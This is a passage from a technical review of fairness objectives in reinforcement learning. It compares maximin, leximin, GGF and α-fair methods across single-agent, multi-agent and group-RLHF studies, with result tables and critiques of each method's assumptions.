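where Vₖ is the user's current expected return, β is between 0 and 1, and τ_w sets the strength of an entropy term that discourages the adversary from putting all the weight on one user. A second algorithm, ARAM, replaces the pull towards equal weights with a pull towards users whose rewards tend to move with those of the worst-off.

With the adversary's entropy term, and ignoring the learner's own entropy bonus, a return vector V scores −τ_w · log Σ exp(−Vₖ/τ_w) against the adversary's best reply. At τ_w = 1, the earlier vectors C = (3, 4, 5), B = (3, 3, 6) and A = (1, 10, 10) score 2.59, 2.28 and 1.00, which matches their leximin order. The score satisfies efficiency, impartiality and equity for any positive τ_w. Its ranking approaches leximin as τ_w shrinks and the ranking by plain average as τ_w grows.

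Byeon and colleagues prove that ERAM's policy and weights converge to the equilibrium of the regularized game when the states and actions are few enough to list in a table. The proof does not cover ARAM or neural networks. It also requires τ_w to be at least 12K(R + τ log|A|)²/(τ(1 − γ)⁴), where K is the number of users, R the largest absolute reward, |A| the number of actions and τ the strength of the learner's entropy bonus. With four users, four actions and γ = 0.99, this bound makes the equilibrium weights equal to within one part in 100 million, whatever R and τ are. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only where the game is almost utilitarian. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and ERAM came close to the true maximin value on small random problems, so the algorithm seems to work far outside the conditions of the proof.

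Byeon and colleagues also tested three traffic settings with five seeds each. The table gives the return of the worst-off direction, or of the worst-off lane in the setting with 16 users.

| Method | 4 users, even traffic | 4 users, uneven traffic | 16 users, uneven traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | −1160 | −2696 | −15,043 |
| ERAM | −1387 | −2732 | −17,334 |
| Park and colleagues (2024) | −1681 | −3510 | −23,663 |
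| GGF-PPO, all weight on the lowest | −1731 | −3501 | −21,663 |
| GGF-DQN, all weight on the lowest | −1838 | −3053 | −17,792 |
| DQN on the average | −2774 | −4245 | −27,499 |

In the first setting, ERAM trained in 111 minutes and the 2024 method in 346. Byeon and colleagues set the GGF-PPO and GGF-DQN baselines to pure maximin, so their results do not show how the halving weights of 2020 would have performed. The ranking of methods also varies between experiments, as the 2024 method had clearly beaten a maximin DQN in its own traffic test but here lost to one in both settings with uneven traffic.

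### Adding limits on cost

A controller may raise the lowest return by using more of a resource such as electricity. In *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) maximize the lowest return subject to limits on total costs, such as electricity use. Each limit has its own weight, which rises while the controller exceeds the limit and otherwise falls, if necessary to zero. They also prove that the slope of the best achievable value with respect to each user's weight equals that user's return under the current policy, so the algorithm no longer needs copies of the network.

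The experiments cover heating and cooling for three groups of floors in a building with a power limit, a walking robot with an energy limit, and 16 traffic lanes with a limit on carbon dioxide emissions. The robot's "users" are its speeds in two directions, so that task involves balancing goals rather than treating parties fairly. Each table cell gives the total cost followed by the lowest return, averaged over five seeds.

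| Task (cost limit) | Constrained maximin | Constrained average | ARAM, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building (180) | 178.7; 639.8 | 171.4; 620.9 | 276.9; 664.3 |
| Robot (50) | 28.3; 92.2 | 47.8; 83.0 | 620.7; 101.3 |
| Traffic (70,000) | 69,147; −25,229 | 67,887; −27,830 | 88,748; −19,700 |

Among the methods that stayed within the limits, the new one had the highest minimum in every task, by 3% in the building and by about 10% in the other two. ARAM had a higher minimum in every task but broke every limit. In the traffic task, an unconstrained learner that maximized the average reached a minimum of −20,434, which was better than the −21,527 reached by the unconstrained 2024 maximin method. So how well an algorithm optimizes can matter more to the worst-off user than which objective it optimizes.

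### Many fair policies from one network

These methods train a policy for one objective, so a designer who wants different GGF weights has to train again. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies*, Siddique and colleagues train a single network that takes both the weights and the state as input. They draw the weights at random during training, and the designer can supply any weights afterwards. The basic version, F-MDQ, chooses actions much as GGF-DQN does. FN-MDQ adds the users' accumulated rewards to the state, and FNS-MDQ also chooses actions at random with learned probabilities.

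The experiments compared the three versions with methods that learn many policies without a fairness objective. They used five seeds and three tasks, which involved two species, three kinds of resource and seven advertised products respectively. The three versions had the highest GGF scores in every task, though they were trained on this function. A more independent measure is hypervolume, which grows as a set of policies covers more of the good trade-offs between users. On this measure, FNS-MDQ clearly led on the resource task, scoring 24.4 against 17.5 for the best rival. Its leads on the species task (2.91 against 2.82) and the advertising task (10.62 against 10.55) were smaller than the reported spread between runs.

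Siddique and colleagues also tested three pairs of weights not used in training, (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1), and report more balanced species densities than with a linear-objective method. But GGF assigns weights by rank, which makes the first and last pairs identical, so the test covers only two distinct objectives, one of which is the plain average.

### Learning from a fixed data set

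Trial and error can be too risky or expensive when real people are involved. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) learns a fair policy from existing records alone. It searches for the occupancy measure that maximizes welfare minus a penalty for straying from the situations and actions in the data, because estimates are unreliable outside them. The method handles welfare functions that sum a strictly concave function of each user's return. That function can be the logarithm, which gives Nash welfare, or a member of a family that approaches maximin as one parameter grows. The GGF does not have this form, because each user's weight depends on the other users' returns.

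The method learns one weight per user along with the policy. For Nash welfare the optimal weight is one divided by the user's return, so a user with half the return of another gets twice the weight.

In a Four-Room task with three goals, one per user, Kim and colleagues gave the algorithm 300 runs recorded from a controller that moved at random. A version that maximized total return reached a total of 0.086, and the Nash version reached 0.082, about 5% less. Jain's index, which is 1 when all returns are equal, was 0.500 for the first version and 0.996 for the Nash version. These values correspond to coefficients of variation of 1.0 and about 0.06. The maze was small, and random movement had already reached every goal.

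### Steering a trained policy

QFair, the method in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment* by Siddique and colleagues, is designed to make an existing controller fairer without retraining it. It trains a second network on records of the original policy in use, with some random actions mixed in. This network takes the state and each user's running total as inputs, and estimates how much each action will eventually add to the GGF of the totals. At run time, the controller multiplies this estimate by a chosen strength, adds it to the original policy's score for each action, and converts the sums into probabilities. Because the second network needs the running totals, the controller has to observe every user's rewards while it operates.

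On the species task, over 20 seeds, the steered policies had the lowest coefficients of variation and the highest minimum populations, ahead even of policies trained on the GGF from the start. A task with four crops, run with only five seeds, went differently:

| Method | Total reward | Reward from the worst-off crop |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 700.32 | 0.01 |
| PPO steered by QFair | 804.14 | 0.03 |
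| GGF-PPO | 483.12 | 52.12 |

Steering raised the total but left the worst-off crop with almost nothing. Training on the GGF helped that crop only with PPO; GGF-A2C and GGF-DQN left it at 0.00 and 0.05. QFair probably failed in part because the second network estimates the outcome of each action assuming the original policy chooses every later one. The original PPO policy harvested one crop almost exclusively. The network therefore assigns no value to a first step towards a neglected patch, because the original policy would probably turn back before reaching it.

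## Experiments with several learning agents and with groups of human raters

In the experiments so far, one controller made every decision. When each user is also an agent, such as a traffic light that serves its own junction, the agents have to coordinate while each sees only part of the state. An agent may also have to give up some of its own reward so that another can have more.

### Planning for the worst-off agent

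Zhang and Shah (2014), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, give each agent its own reward but keep central control. They look for the joint policy π that maximizes

min over i of ψ(i, π) + (ε/n)·Σ ψ(i, π),

where ψ(i, π) is agent i's expected discounted return, n is the number of agents and ε is a small positive number. The second term makes the solution efficient, which maximin alone does not guarantee. It breaks ties by the total, though, not by the second-lowest return. It therefore ranks (3, 3, 7) above (3, 4, 5), and leximin does the opposite.

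A linear program over occupancy measures solves the problem exactly but becomes too large as agents are added. Zhang and Shah's faster method uses a game between a planner and an adversary, like the one Byeon and colleagues later used for learning. The algorithm solves a version of the game with only a few policies and agents, adds each player's best reply, and repeats until neither player can improve by adding another.

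One experiment simulated a factory line where four work cells share 20 units of a resource. Maximizing the total return gave the cells 117, 184, 291 and 444. The fair policy gave each cell 251, and the total fell by only 3%. Computing the fair policy with the linear program took 22 minutes. The game formulation, with some approximations, took 35 seconds, but the lowest return of any cell was about 4% lower.

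This is planning with a known model and a central controller that can coordinate random choices. Zhang and Shah point out that if each agent follows only its own part of a random joint policy, the result may no longer be optimal. A standard example is a game in which two people choose separately between a film and a ballet. If both choose the film, the first person gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose the ballet, these payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. A shared coin toss gives each an average of 1.5, but separate coin tosses give each only 0.75. Without memory or a shared signal, the highest average the worse-off person can get is 1, when both always choose the film or both always choose the ballet. With memory, they could alternate between the two and both average close to 1.5. The 2020 result that some stationary policy does as well as any other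 policy therefore does not extend to agents that randomize separately.

### Rewarding agents for staying near the average

Jiang and Lu (2019), in *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a learning method called FEN. Agent i's reward in FEN is

(ū/c) / (0.1 + |uᵢ/ū − 1|),

where uᵢ is the agent's average reward so far, ū is the mean of these averages over all agents, and c is a constant. The reward rises with the group's mean and falls as the agent moves away from it in either direction. Every 25 or 50 steps, a controller inside each agent chooses among several sub-policies. One of them pursues the agent's own reward, and the others learn distinct behaviors that leave resources to other agents. Agents can estimate ū by repeatedly averaging their figures with those of nearby agents, a procedure known as gossip.

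In a job-scheduling test, four agents share a resource that only one can use at a time, so an equal split gives each at most a quarter of the time. FEN agents kept the resource in use 90% of the time, and the worst-off agent had it for 18%. Agents trained to maximize the minimum used it 47% of the time, and the worst-off agent had it for 7%. In a second test, ten agents collect items and become larger and faster with each one. The worst-off agent collected 79 items among FEN agents, 1 among selfish agents, and none among agents trained to maximize the minimum. In both tests, training on the minimum therefore produced a lower minimum than FEN, which trains agents on a measure of equality. Jiang and Lu explain that the minimum in the second test is always close to zero, which gives the agents almost nothing to learn from.

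But FEN's reward has its own flaw. Each agent's reward is 3.3/c when the returns are (3, 1) and 10/c when they are (1, 1), so both agents receive more reward for (1, 1), even though it lowers one agent's return and raises neither's. Jiang and Lu prove that their optimum is efficient, but they assume that the agents can divide the resources in any proportion.

### Separating an agent's own return from the group's welfare

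In *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020) directly optimize a welfare function φ(J₁, …, J_D), where Jₖ is user k's expected discounted return. Each user's return is assigned to one agent, though an agent may serve several users. For φ they use either the GGF, with each weight half the one before, or α-fairness, which sums J^(1−α)/(1−α) over users. Setting α = 1 gives Nash welfare, and the ranking approaches leximin as α grows. The experiments use α = 0.9, which is close to Nash welfare.

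To improve φ, each agent needs information about how its actions affect all users. Each agent therefore estimates its advantage, which is how much better its users did than expected after an action, and sends the estimate to the others. It then multiplies the advantages it receives by the current welfare weights, adds them up, and makes its recent actions more likely if the sum is positive. This signal is noisy because when a distant agent happens to do well, all the other agents' actions get some of the credit.

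Zimmer and colleagues' method, SOTO, deals with this by giving each agent two policy networks. The self-oriented network learns only from the agent's own advantage. The team-oriented network learns from the weighted sum, and its inputs are the agent's observations, its neighbors' estimated returns and the self-oriented network's action probabilities. The agent can copy those probabilities when it has fallen behind its neighbors and depart from them when it is ahead.

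At the start of each episode and after each batch of experience, an agent uses its self-oriented network with probability β and its team-oriented network otherwise. β falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first half of training, after which the self-oriented network no longer changes. Agents therefore learn to obtain reward before they learn to share it. When Zimmer and colleagues trained a single network on the self-oriented signal and then on the team-oriented one, it forgot much of what it had learned from the self-oriented signal.

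After training, agents send only their estimated returns, and only to neighbors. During training they also send advantages, either to all agents or, in the fully decentralized version, only to neighbors. With ten agents, three neighbors each and batches of 50 steps, this comes to about 12 numbers per agent per step when advantages go to all agents and 6 when they go only to neighbors. Zimmer and colleagues give a figure of 30 for FEN with their settings, but in Jiang and Lu's algorithm agents gossip only once every 25 or 50 steps, which would lower that figure.

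They give exact results only for job scheduling, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Advantages shared with | Resource in use | Coefficient of variation | Worst-off agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | nobody | 100% | 1.64 | 0.00 |
| FEN, exact average | not used | 93% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| One network, GGF | all agents | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| SOTO, GGF | all agents | 91% | 0.12 | 0.20 |
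| SOTO, α-fair | all agents | 94% | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| FEN, gossip | not used | 72% | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| SOTO, GGF | neighbors | 87% | 1.07 | 0.02 |
| SOTO, α-fair | neighbors | 94% | 1.61 | 0.00 |

When all agents shared their advantages, optimizing the GGF helped the worst-off agent more than FEN did, but the second network made no difference. When agents could send messages only to neighbors, SOTO left the worst-off agent with almost nothing, and the α-fair version was hardly fairer than selfish behavior. FEN did slightly better in this setting, though the runs varied widely and its gossip could reach any agent. Neighbors in this task are agents one square away, so an agent often could not know that another was getting nothing.

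SOTO's advantage was clearer in the other, harder tests, although Zimmer and colleagues report those results only in charts. In the item-collecting task, SOTO with the GGF had a higher total, a higher minimum and a lower coefficient of variation than either FEN or a single network. With nine traffic lights on a three-by-three grid, it had the shortest waits, while FEN's performance collapsed. Zimmer and colleagues suggest that when several FEN agents chose poor sub-policies at once, the average dropped and the other agents lowered their own performance to match it. The preference for (1, 1) over (3, 1) would produce this behavior.

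They also prove a bound on how far this kind of learning can fall short of the best achievable welfare. The bound depends partly on how strongly agents affect one another, which the method does not account for, and the proof assumes that expected returns are concave in the policies' parameters. This assumption fails in the film-and-ballet game, where averaging "always film" and "always ballet" lowers both players' returns to 0.75. For neural networks, the theorem guarantees only a local optimum, and only where the returns are locally concave.

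### Newer multi-agent methods

Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026) drop the concavity assumption in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They maximize α-fair welfare, which approaches maximin only as α becomes large, and use the Gini index only for evaluation. The agents update their policies one after another, each accounting for the changes already made. Each agent's advantage is divided by roughly the α-th power of its expected return, so at α = 1.5 an agent with half the return of another gets 2.8 times the weight, compared with twice the weight under Nash welfare.

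Xu and colleagues prove that in finite games with positive rewards, no round of exact updates lowers welfare. They also prove that any policies the updates converge to form a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise welfare by changing its policy alone. Such an equilibrium may not maximize welfare. In the film-and-ballet game, it is an equilibrium for every positive α if each player chooses by a separate coin toss, although both would gain if they always went to the film.

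In two simulated social dilemmas, one about overharvesting apples and the other about who cleans a shared river, a higher α mostly lowered the Gini index. Agents trained with the fair algorithms also collected slightly more apples than agents trained to maximize the total, but an earlier method based on Nash welfare seemed to do better in the river task. Above α = 1, training often became unstable because it depended too heavily on whichever agent was learning worst, so it is doubtful that raising α further would be a practical way to reach maximin or leximin.

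*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) leaves the agents selfish and adds a mediator, a separate learner that decides who moves first at each step. In the film-and-ballet game, the leader picks their favorite and the other agent follows, so a permanent leader gets twice as much as the follower. The mediator uses the maximin objective, choosing leaders to maximize the lowest expected return. The GGF could replace the minimum, but the paper does not test this.

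The mediator also records what each agent has received, and it can reward an agent that acted fairly by letting it lead again. Acting fairly can then benefit even a self-interested agent. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi report that their returns were fairer than those of several baselines, and they prove convergence to optimally fair policies under certain conditions. They assume that followers take whichever action gives them the highest immediate reward and that everyone knows how the followers will respond.

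### Language models and groups of raters

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly without moving too far from its original behavior. A single reward model averages over raters who disagree. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best policy for a given group. This bound grows as the group becomes smaller and its preferences more distinctive.

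Their alternative treats each group of raters as a user. It doesn't need to know the groups in advance, only how many there are:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
3. Find the group with the lowest expected reward under the current language model.
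4. Update the language model to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, then return to step 3.

Step 3 has the same weakness as the method of Zhong and colleagues. It compares rewards across groups, but the raters' choices alone cannot determine which group is worst off.

In a first experiment with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 80% of the simulated raters preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training on a single reward produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, and GPT-4 simulated the raters and judged the results. The table shows how often each group preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 50 prompts. The ratios give the relative sizes of groups A and B in the single-reward training data.

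| Preference set | MaxMin-RLHF: A, B | Single reward, 1:1: A, B | Single reward, 10:1: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

With a 10:1 majority, the single-reward model served the minority worse than the original model had, and MaxMin-RLHF avoided this in all three sets. Each figure comes from 50 prompts and has a sampling error of around 7 percentage points, so the consistent pattern is stronger evidence than any single difference. The majority did no worse under MaxMin-RLHF, which suggests that the two groups' preferences were largely compatible. The test therefore shows that a minority need not be neglected, but it gives little evidence about what happens when one group can gain only at another's expense.

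*MPO* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as unstable to train because its objectives compete, and as computationally demanding because it needs several reward models and repeated reinforcement learning. *MPO* proposes combining preferences after training instead.

### The other groups' own best results

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, raise a more basic objection to Group Robust Preference Optimization, a 2024 method that tells the model which group a user belongs to and minimizes the largest training loss of any group. They point out that a group whose loss is below the maximum can still be far from the best result it could have had. The same is true of MaxMin-RLHF, because maximin ignores everyone except the worst-off.

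Leximin would answer part of this objection. Suppose that the lowest achievable loss is 0.59 for group 1 and 0.10 for group 2, and that three policies are available:

| Policy | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Largest excess over a group's own best |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| R | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

If only P and Q are available, they tie on largest loss, and leximin picks Q. When the groups don't overlap and the model can treat each one separately, leximin would bring every group to its own best result, because improving one group's result doesn't worsen another's. But once R is available, both leximin and minimizing the largest loss choose it. Group 1's loss falls by 0.01, while group 2's ends up 0.48 above its best. Leximin therefore prevents the neglect of a group only when that neglect doesn't benefit any other group.

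Minimizing the largest excess loss over each group's own best answer would select Q. That standard has a drawback too, because a group for which every available answer is bad has little excess loss and so gets no priority.

Brodkey and colleagues also compare each group's utility with the best it could get, but they use a ratio. A group's distortion is the average utility it would get from its best fixed distribution over answers, divided by the average utility it gets from the learned policy. Their algorithm, GLHF, bounds this ratio for every group at once, even when groups overlap. With unlimited data the bound is (β/2)(e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1), where β measures how reliably raters choose the answer they value more. The bound rises from 1.08 at β = 1 to 2.07 at β = 4 because more reliable raters' choices give less information about how strongly they prefer one answer.

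One experiment used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as their utilities and gave the algorithm one simulated comparison per person. The worst distortion across six overlapping groups averaged 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with a method that learns one distribution for everybody. Choosing coffees at random scored 1.12, so learning a single distribution from the whole population's preferences left the worst-served group worse off than random choice did. In another experiment, a language model playing different personas rated six written answers, and the figures were 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for the single distribution and 1.74 for random choice. Both experiments involved choosing among a few fixed options, not training a language model. Neither included a policy trained for the worst-off group, so they don't show how much worse such a policy would do on this measure.
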